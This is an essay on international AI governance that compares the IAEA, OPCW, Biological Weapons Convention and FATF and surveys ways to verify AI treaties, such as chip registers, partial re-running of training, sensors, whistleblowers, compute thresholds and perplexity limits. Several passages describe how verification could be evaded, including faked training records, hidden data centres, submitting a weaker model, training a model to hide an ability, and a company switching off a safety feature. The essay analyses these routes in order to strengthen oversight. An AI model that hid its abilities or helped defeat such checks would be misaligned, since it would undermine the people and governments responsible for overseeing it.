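Gray thinks living organisations differ from zombies mainly in attracting capable staff and giving them enough independence to carry out policy. She had no direct measure of talent, so she used the extra pay the US State Department gives employees for working in unpleasant or dangerous cities. The Southern African Development Community is based in Gaborone, Botswana, where the State Department pays no such bonus. A rival organisation with many of the same members is in Lusaka, Zambia, where the bonus rose from 10% in 1997 to 20% in 2007. Across her sample, organisations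 in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies, and those with more independent staff were more likely to be alive.

The hardship bonus is a rough guide at best, because it also reflects poverty and violence, which can hold back trade regardless of who works at the headquarters. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations is based in Jakarta, which had a 25% bonus, yet she classes the organisation as alive.

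Gray's more recent paper, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), is more favourable to inactive organisations. She points out that a stagnant body can preserve its legal authority, working relationships and institutional memory until politics changes. She advises governments to find out whether such a body lacks political support or capable staff before trying to reform it. More money for staff won't help an AI agency whose leading members don't want it to act.

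### What the statistics can establish

Researchers can't assign countries to treaties at random, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, some countries joined because they had never wanted nuclear weapons, while others wanted them and joined under pressure. Both kinds look the same in the data because a government with nuclear ambitions has reason to hide them.

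Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are tempted by them. All 80 join the treaty, along with 10 of the tempted countries. Half of the tempted members and half of the tempted non-members then start a weapons programme. About 6% of members have a programme (5 of 90), compared with 50% of non-members (5 of 10), so the treaty looks very effective although it has done nothing. The same kind of bias can make a useful human rights treaty appear harmful, if the governments with the worst records are especially keen to sign.

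CSIS counts 13 statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The study CSIS rates most highly, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. Hidden motives may explain part of that gap, but they would have to be very strong to explain all of it. So one security treaty could have a large effect even though the average effect of such treaties is poor.

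The same caution applies to the finding on enforcement. States accept penalties most readily when they expect to comply anyway, so treaties with penalties may do better partly because their members were more willing to begin with. The statistics can show which features tend to accompany success, but individual cases are better for seeing how a feature worked or what happened when it was missing.

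### Nuclear inspections in Iraq and Iran

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. In the 1980s it secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad that the agency's inspectors visited regularly. They checked the buildings and material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. They discovered the undeclared work in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

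Afina and Lewis call the agency "extraordinarily successful" in its inspections and treat Iraq as the exception. But Iraq showed a weakness in the system, because the inspectors had done roughly what was expected of them. They could in principle ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but in practice they verified declarations and didn't look for secret plants.

The agency's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997, six years after the discovery. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit other locations with 24 hours' notice and take samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. But the protocol is voluntary, so states with something to hide can refuse it.

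Iran's secret nuclear programme, described in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), tested the stronger system. Iran ran the programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Whistleblowers revealed it, inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council. The sanctions that followed led to the JCPOA nuclear deal, which took effect in 2016. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran later stepped up enrichment, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

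On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* while the attacks were under way. He thinks an AI agency would most need access to the chip supply chain and large data centres, and a reputation for reporting facts without taking sides. The IAEA largely had this kind of access and reputation in Iran, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings, but that wasn't enough to prevent a war.

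Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could track large-scale uranium enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. The JCPOA tried to make this uncertainty tolerable by keeping Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to respond if its leaders decided to build one. Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the deal had survived.

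Iran is therefore poor evidence that inspections don't work. Inspectors established the facts, and sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiating table. The arrangement broke down after a powerful government abandoned the bargain behind it, which no inspectorate could have stopped. More broadly, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea, the only country to withdraw, tested its first bomb three years after it left.

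### Chemical weapons in Syria and Ukraine

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger formal powers than the IAEA. It checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, and can send inspectors to any member state. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" with as little as 12 hours' notice. No member had requested one by the time Wasil wrote in 2024. An accusation strains diplomatic relations, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

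Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Within a year an international operation removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. This was a major achievement, but Syria hadn't declared everything, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine.

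In 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Tougher measures needed the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria with its veto. The OPCW reached a decision while the Security Council deadlocked over the same evidence, mainly because their voting rules differed.

The case against Russia itself went less far. Washington concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and it imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but Wasil noted that the organisation had opened no official investigation. He concludes that compliance with any agreement will rise and fall with relations between the great powers. He would therefore use an AI agreement to gain time for safety research, but would not expect it to last forever.

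### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or one of its allies may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and Moscow admitted the cause only in 1992.

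Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol on inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Instead of an inspectorate, the convention got a three-person support unit, which organises meetings and collects voluntary declarations.

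The convention did help to make biological weapons disreputable, and few governments would now openly claim a right to them. Its broad wording has also remained useful as technology has changed. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* lists it among the most important treaties for biosecurity and notes that none of them explicitly mentions synthetic biology, although lawyers generally read such treaties as covering new technologies. A broad ban on dangerous AI could remain useful in the same way. But when a leading power cheated on a vast scale, nobody could prove it for well over a decade.

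### Money laundering rules without a treaty

The Group of Seven (G7) industrial countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has no treaty, no inspectors with a right of entry and only a small secretariat. It publishes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and teams of experts, mostly on loan from member governments, evaluate how well each country follows them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" while they fix the problems, and the worst cases go on a "black list".

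Banks face heavy fines at home if they handle criminal money, so they check customers from countries on the grey list more thoroughly, charge them more or refuse their business. Governments therefore work hard to get off the list. While Pakistan was on it from 2018 to 2022, it passed a series of financial laws and imprisoned the leader of a militant group for financing terrorism. The United Arab Emirates and Turkey also carried out reforms and got off the list in 2024.

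Most governments want access to international banking far more than they want to protect money launderers. A state that believes its survival depends on a weapon will accept greater losses to keep it, and North Korea has spent many years on the Financial Action Task Force's black list without changing course. A state's power also affects whether it is listed. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but for at least two years afterwards it put Russia on neither its black list nor its grey list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

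It is easier to show that listing a country changes its laws than that it reduces crime, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. A government may also pass a model statute and rarely enforce it. An AI body that graded countries on their safety laws could have the same problems.

### The features that seem to matter

The table compares the four bodies on six features that their supporters and critics often credit for success or blame for failure.

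| Feature | IAEA | OPCW | Biological Weapons Convention | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to undeclared sites | Yes, in states that accept the Additional Protocol | Yes, by challenge inspection | None | None |
| Technical staff | Own inspectors and laboratories | Own inspectors and laboratory | A few administrators | Small secretariat, with experts on loan |
| Funding | Compulsory dues | Compulsory dues | Small dues, often late | Members' contributions |
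| Can one state block a finding? | No, the board can vote | No, two-thirds of members can decide | Usually, because members work by consensus | In principle, because members work by consensus |
| Cost of a breach | Sanctions, subject to a Security Council veto | Loss of votes; sanctions subject to a veto | Complaint to the Security Council, subject to a veto | Higher costs and extra checks from banks |
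| Benefit of membership | Civil nuclear technology | Freer trade in some chemicals | A promise of scientific cooperation | Normal access to banking |

The strongest evidence supports **penalties for breach**. Hoffman's team found that enforcement was the only one of the four mechanisms associated with better results, and the task force gets results using almost no other mechanism. Sanctions also helped bring Iran to a deal, while the Soviet Union faced no comparable penalty for its biological weapons. The statistical evidence is only a correlation, and the cases are few.

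Penalties may also affect countries other than the one that cheats. Kaplow (2014) argues that an institution's track record influences later compliance when each state's willingness to comply depends on the others. He found strong support for this in data on nuclear non-proliferation violations. If so, an AI body that left an early breach unpunished could have more trouble getting its other members to comply.

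The evidence for **access to undeclared sites** is good, though it comes from one very clear case. In Iraq, a large programme went unnoticed because inspectors lacked this access. A formal right of access may achieve little by itself, because members can be reluctant to invoke it and inspectors need to know where to look. In Iran, whistleblowers provided that knowledge, so protecting people who report violations may help as much as adding another team of inspectors.

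The evidence on **technical staff** is moderate and comes mostly from other kinds of organisation. Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* studied 53 organisations that five donor governments had evaluated. It rated their independence on a six-point scale that combined voting rules, sources of income and officials' survey answers about whether staff could propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda. Each extra point was associated with a performance rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Independence on paper was not significantly associated with performance.

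The World Food Programme (WFP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) illustrate Lall's point. Both include almost every state, work on hunger and have about 4,000 full-time staff. The WFP had the eighth-best average rating among 50 organisations, and the FAO had the fifth-worst. Lall finds more independence in practice where staff have technical qualifications or do research, and where organisations work closely with partners outside government. He thinks national governments' narrow interests do more damage than officials acting outside governments' control, and a University of Oxford summary of his later book repeats that conclusion. But he acknowledges that governments may give successful organisations more freedom, in which case good performance would explain some of the independence.

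The case for **decisions no single state can block** is also moderate. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) followed 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and found that those that moved towards majority voting produced more decisions in the long run. Giving more authority to international officials had no such effect by itself. However, the study did not measure whether the decisions solved problems, and the Financial Action Task Force is effective even though it works by consensus.

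States also want something in return for giving up a veto. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* says that states join organisations that require unanimity more readily, because others can't easily exploit them, and comply more. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that 41% of organisations that decide unanimously have a clause allowing members to leave, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per state. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto, an easy exit or both. The IAEA already uses one compromise, in which a majority can declare a breach but the great powers can veto the Security Council's response. Even if they do, the breach is on record, so individual governments can impose their own penalties.

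**Benefits for members** may make a body more effective, though the evidence is only suggestive. Trade and finance treaties work even without formal penalties, perhaps because members gain by keeping them and lose business by breaking them. Many states accepted nuclear inspections to get reactors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. The effect of such benefits is hard to separate from members' existing interests, since a country that wants open trade may lower its barriers even without a treaty.

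The evidence for **secure funding** is weakest. Gray describes dying organisations whose members stop paying dues and send junior officials to meetings, but members may stop paying because they have already lost interest. Lall's scale includes income from outside governments but doesn't isolate its effect. The IAEA gets about a quarter of its regular budget from the United States, so even a respected inspectorate is exposed to one government's decisions. Secure funding is a sensible precaution, but no study here shows how much difference it makes.

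### Where private companies change the comparison

Private ownership doesn't rule out inspection, since the OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants every year under procedures that protect trade secrets. This matters for AI because Hatz lists the role of private developers among the common objections to comparing it with nuclear weapons. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. American drug companies worried about what inspectors might learn under the proposed biological weapons protocol. AI developers have more in common with the drug companies. Their most valuable property is a file of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies that file has most of what the company spent its money on.

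An AI body would also struggle to hire, because it would compete for staff with the companies it inspected, which can pay many times a UN salary. The organisations Gray studied compete with other international bodies. An AI body could borrow experts from companies or national institutes, much as the Financial Action Task Force borrows evaluators from governments. But experts from a developer would have a conflict of interest, and those from a national institute might hesitate to criticise their own country's companies.

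Lall's advice is hard to apply to AI for the same reason. He found that organisations resist pressure from governments better when they have strong partners outside government. In AI, developers are the potential partners with the most money, computing power and knowledge. An agency that relied on them for independence from governments could become dependent on the companies instead. Universities, insurers and non-profit testers would be safer partners, but they have less to offer.

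Penalties are also hard to apply, because treaties bind states while companies do most of the dangerous work. A government could honestly promise that its developers would obey a limit and still fail to notice a breach. Financial regulation suggests a partial answer. Banks enforce the grey list because regulators punish them when they ignore it. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to certified countries would make chip suppliers enforcers in the same way, and governments could extend it to cloud companies. Brundage thinks the narrow supply chain makes AI hardware easier to monitor than nuclear technology. But the largest cloud companies develop frontier models or invest in companies that do, so some enforcers would be policing themselves.

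Afina and Lewis prefer a different precedent for commercial AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to test drugs in stages and can refuse to let them sell a drug. The FDA is a national agency, and no international security body has its kind of authority over private firms. Its model suits products that are dangerous once they reach customers, but is less suited to an AI system that could cause harm while still in the developer's data centre, before anybody applies for approval.

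Speed could matter even more. Whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret programme in August 2002, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Even that late, the sanctions were useful, because Iran needed years to build an enrichment industry. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although he thinks it equally possible that the worst activities will need months. For example, a company could switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. Inspectors who knew the location of every large data centre might still miss the change, and a penalty four years later would do nothing about the first offence.

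## Whether a body could check compliance

An inspector at a uranium plant can weigh the material and compare the result with the operator's records. An inspector in an AI data centre would see rows of servers that look the same whether they are training a prohibited model or recommending films. Working out what the chips have been doing, without learning enough to steal the model, is harder than finding the data centre.

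Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give one of the fullest accounts of how compliance might be checked. Most of them work at RAND, an American research organisation, and they interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security and international relations. They think states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. But until researchers make substantial progress, they expect cheats to be able to get round the methods that need new equipment.

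### What there is to check

A body might have to track chips, data centres, training runs, finished models and the use of models inside companies, each harder to see than the one before. A few factories make the advanced chips, and a large data centre is a building with an enormous electricity supply. A training run leaves files and an electricity bill. A finished model is a file that somebody can copy onto a few disks. Models used only inside a company may leave no public trace. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best released one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

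In the scheme that Baker and his co-authors describe, companies and states first declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they used them for. Inspectors then need to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The models, data and code involved obeyed the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

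A careful cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose they would catch a false record 90% of the time, a forbidden model 80%, secret work in a known data centre 60% and a hidden data centre 30%. The cheat would then hide a data centre and face about a 30% chance of being caught, however good the other checks are. In the two-state game described earlier, where the chance of detection times the penalty had to exceed 2, a penalty of 4 wouldn't deter cheating at that rate. Adding a second, independent way of finding hidden data centres, also 30% effective, would raise the chance to 51%, just enough for the same penalty to deter. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Baker and colleagues want several overlapping methods.

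Their scheme covers only jobs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

A chip register would work rather like a land registry. The manufacturer gives each advanced chip an identity that is hard to fake, and owners report every sale and move until the chip is scrapped. Inspectors visit a small random sample to check that the chips are at their registered locations. If an owner of 100,000 chips has secretly moved 2% of them, checking 150 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Belfield, who wants to tie chip sales to safety rules, would start with identities and a register, then add random audits, and later add security features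 inside the chips.

The register's weakness is that it omits chips sold before it existed. Baker and his co-authors cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100 chips in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Inspectors could trace many older chips, but each year of unregistered sales adds to the work.

Satellite images can help to find large data centres, especially when analysts combine them with infrared images, suppliers' records and news reports. Belfield expected that by 2030 a single frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. A site that size is hard to miss, but a state could disguise it or spread the work over many smaller sites, so the RAND team treats satellite images as a supplement. Power readings from inside the building would help inspectors tell whether the chips are training a model or serving its users, because the two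 draw power in different patterns, but the readings wouldn't identify the model.

Site inspection would fill some of these gaps. Inspectors could compare a data centre with its plans during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms. They could also install tamper-evident cameras. To look for undeclared chips, they would need the right to enter undeclared sites, which the IAEA lacked in practice in Iraq.

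### What carries over from nuclear inspections

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools the IAEA uses to check whether countries keep their nuclear commitments. For each, she assessed whether it had an AI equivalent, how hard that would be to build, whether it needed several countries, who would want it and how soon it could start. Many of the tools measure nuclear material, so they can't be applied directly to software. She thinks a few of the others could guide policy in the near future.

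Her three worked examples differ widely in feasibility. She rates a public database of open information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. An independent research group could build one for AI without permission from any government or developer. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Developers already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks, but they can stop at any time.

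Full inventories of the hardware in each data centre get a low rating because no international body can demand them, although companies presumably know what equipment they own. Some verification tools therefore can't work until a body exists, so waiting for all of them to be ready before founding one would be circular.

The database is rated highly because it would be easy to build. The rating doesn't measure how much cheating it would catch, which would be limited because it would contain only information that was already public. At the IAEA, such information is useful because analysts compare it with what states declare and what inspectors find. Krawec recommends combining the same sources for AI, and also recommends a research programme on verification, possibly within an existing organisation such as the OECD.

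### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors can test a developer's account of a training run without repeating the whole run:

1. The developer saves the model at regular intervals during training, with the code and data it used between saves.
2. It deposits a digital fingerprint of each save, so that it can't quietly alter the records later.
3. Inspectors pick some of the intervals at random and repeat the training for those alone, on chips they trust.
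4. They compare their results with the developer's. Large clusters rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so the inspectors have to allow small differences.

If the developer faked one interval in twenty, re-running 20 intervals gives a 64% chance of catching at least one fake, and re-running 60 gives a 95% chance. For a run with 10,000 intervals, re-running 60 would take 0.6% of the original compute. This assumes that inspectors recognise a fake when they re-run it. Researchers have shown that a cheat might be able to produce plausible records of work that never happened, and the extra tests needed to expose such records are unfinished.

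Even a perfect re-run only confirms the work that the developer declared. To find undeclared work, inspectors would estimate how much computing the chips could have done, for example from their power use, and subtract what the declared jobs used. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% margin of error leaves room for 5,000 chips to do undeclared work, which is a large-scale project by the RAND definition.

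Belfield describes a lighter check, based on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips that should be idle. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with unreported work. The auditor learns nothing about the content of that work.

Secrecy is the main political obstacle to checking compliance, because the records to be checked include the model itself. One answer is a small, isolated computing centre that each side guards against the other. The inspectors supply and secure the machines, so they can trust the results. The developer's government controls everything that leaves the building, so it can limit the output to little more than "pass" or "fail". Human inspectors who devised new tests during the inspection would find more problems, but would also learn more of the developer's secrets. If AI inspectors became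 reliable enough, they could do the same work and have their memories wiped afterwards.

### Devices on or beside the chips

A chip feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to run, and that software could sign a log of each job the chip runs. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted information into a program that both have examined and get back only the agreed result. A government could use it to test a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

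The pilot involved willing partners. Under a treaty, the state that owned the chips might try to defeat their security, and the record so far isn't encouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certificate. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in similar security technologies made by Intel and its rival AMD. Some flaws are built into the hardware, and no update can fix them. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

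Some designers would go further and make chips that block forbidden work. That would turn verification into enforcement, but whoever controlled the blocking mechanism could also shut down another country's computing. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk.

Separate devices beside the chips avoid some of these problems, because owners could add them to existing data centres and specialists could design them purely for security. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would record power use or heat. Both sides could agree on an open design, watch the manufacturing and take random devices apart to look for spying equipment. But the most thorough taps would require new versions of the hardware around the chips. Installing one sensor per chip would mean making millions, while one per rack would be cheaper but less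 precise.

Very little money had gone into this by early 2025. Baker and his co-authors mention $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024, and they expected hardware methods to receive $2 million to $10 million in grants in 2025. The estimate cited earlier puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at more than 30,000 times the top of that range.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

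The methods most ready for use rely on people who work at AI companies. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. A company would find it difficult to keep that many people quiet about a breach. A whistleblower programme could let employees see, in confidence, what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage them to speak up. Inspectors could also interview staff on a narrow list of agreed questions and look for inconsistencies.

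National intelligence agencies would do much of the remaining work of checking compliance, as they do for the IAEA, which has often learned of violations from them. This affects who should run the inspections. A neutral body could more easily convince states that it wasn't stealing their secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would have no spies of its own. Baker and his co-authors suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

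Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a small, vetted team that was ready to lie. Such a team might defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the two are less independent than they look. Teams may also shrink as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Recursive self-improvement would leave fewer human witnesses to the activity that many governments most want to watch, though some would remain, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres.

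### How a compute threshold ages

Governments like compute thresholds because they can apply them before a model exists, when nobody knows what it can do. By the time Belfield wrote in 2024, 10^26 operations had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

But training methods improve, so the same capability takes less compute each year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates this effect by comparing the growth in models' capabilities with the growth in training compute, and attributing what compute doesn't explain to better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years, or about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

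The table shows what this would mean for inspectors. It assumes a training run of 100 days on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same capability in two years | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
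| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 290 |

At the sixfold rate, a job that the RAND methods would easily cover becomes too small for them within two years. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 800 chips would fall within the margin of error. The estimate is an average over many models, and some advances may help only very large projects, so the computing needed for any particular capability could fall more slowly or more quickly.

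Changing the threshold every year wouldn't fully solve this, because its two proposed purposes require moving it in opposite directions. Belfield wants it to rise over time, so that it covers only the few largest systems. A treaty meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from careless users would have to lower it about sixfold a year, and would soon be regulating universities and small companies. The RAND team accepts that no inspectorate could indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They think an inspectorate should monitor the newest systems, so that governments have time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

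A treaty with a compute threshold of 10^26 would already have exempted most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of them used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum commenter backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes the later stages of training and called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied, fairly, that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Tracking chips is still worthwhile, since Kaplan ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

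Developers can also improve a model in other ways. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning from larger initial training runs to models that reason for longer before they answer, and that this shift weakens rules based on the size of the initial run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its combined index of capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

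### Capability tests and perplexity

A body could measure what models can do instead of measuring compute. Capability tests come closest to what governments care about, although, as the proposals for a conditional treaty showed, they can't certify that a system is safe. They also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A treaty that named this exam would no longer have a useful measure. An index that combines many tests stays useful longer, because its managers can add harder ones.

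Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model. A company could submit a weaker one, or train a model to hide an ability. Testing the products a company sells to the public would not cover the models it keeps for itself.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the correct next token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His proposal led to OpenAI's call that November for limits on AI capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single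 AI Speed Limit*, agrees that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Kaplan also finds it useful for research, because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be. But he has three objections to using it as a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.
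- Companies could easily game it.
- A limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on how much the first objection matters. Among downloadable reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, particularly once a cap gives companies a reason to put all their effort into other improvements.

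In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example of how a company could game the limit. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any word containing that letter. Auditors would notice that, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into fragments or trained its model to predict several words at once, since it could have good reasons for doing so. Larsen, Lifland and Westover therefore want outside auditors who can read the training code and data and try to draw out the model's hidden abilities.

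They also worry that companies under the limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that capabilities could jump if somebody stole the methods or broke the agreement. They support the proposal anyway, because it would slow development for a while and set a standard that others could improve. They reply that Kaplan's first objection shows the limit is incomplete but gives no reason to reject it as one limit among several.

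That seems right for a voluntary scheme among companies. For a treaty, gaming is the more serious problem, since a government might help its companies do it. Compute would work better as a first filter to decide which developers need inspection. Once inside, inspectors could run perplexity and capability tests, among other things. Anthropic has proposed other measures that would also need inside access: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its compute. The share of research done by AI is a more direct sign of recursive self-improvement than perplexity.

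### What has to be ready before a treaty

| Method | What it can show | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach, if somebody talks | Legal protection and regular contact with inspectors |
| Public database and satellite images | Announced models and large sites | Funding and analysts |
| Site inspection | Which chips are present, and signs of tampering | A right of entry and trained staff |
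| Chip register | Where chips are and who owns them | Secure identities and a search for older chips |
| Partial re-running | Whether a declared training run is genuine | Better tests for false records, and computing centres both sides trust |
| Power sensors and network taps | Undeclared work in known data centres | Design, testing and mass production |
| Security features in chips | A detailed record of the work | New designs, years of attacks by friendly experts, and replacement of weak chips |

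Baker and colleagues don't estimate how many years the technical methods need. They recommend piloting the equipment, then having the best available experts try to defeat it, and only then mass-producing it. States that signed a treaty before this work was finished would have to rely mainly on people, inspections and a register. Those might be enough to check compliance with a limit on the largest training runs, which use tens of thousands of chips and involve hundreds of staff. They would work poorly for a ban on particular research methods, or for rules about what a company does with its own models.

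Two of the preparations, registering chips and saving training records, become less useful each year they are delayed. Each new shipment of unregistered chips makes a complete register harder to achieve, and a developer that doesn't save its training records now can't show them to an inspector later. Neither step requires governments to agree on how dangerous AI is. The United States could require chip identities on its own because few companies make the chips, and developers could start keeping the records voluntarily. Research on sensors and secure chips could also begin without a treaty, although companies may hesitate to manufacture millions of devices until a treaty commits governments to using them.

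A treaty could get round that hesitation by starting with declarations and inspections, then making the sensors compulsory once they had withstood an agreed set of attacks. It would also have to let the body change its own thresholds. The UN's advisers allowed 36 months to set up verification. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start of that period would take 1/216 as many by the end. On the assumptions in the earlier table, that is about 130 chips running for 100 days.

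## What the existing AI bodies can and cannot do

Governments have set up or joined six international AI bodies since 2020. These bodies compare testing methods, summarise research, hold meetings and promise to share technology. None has a mandate to check the chips and training records that inspectors would need to see. Some member governments have stronger powers at home, so people can easily credit an international body with something that one government did.

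### The network of safety institutes

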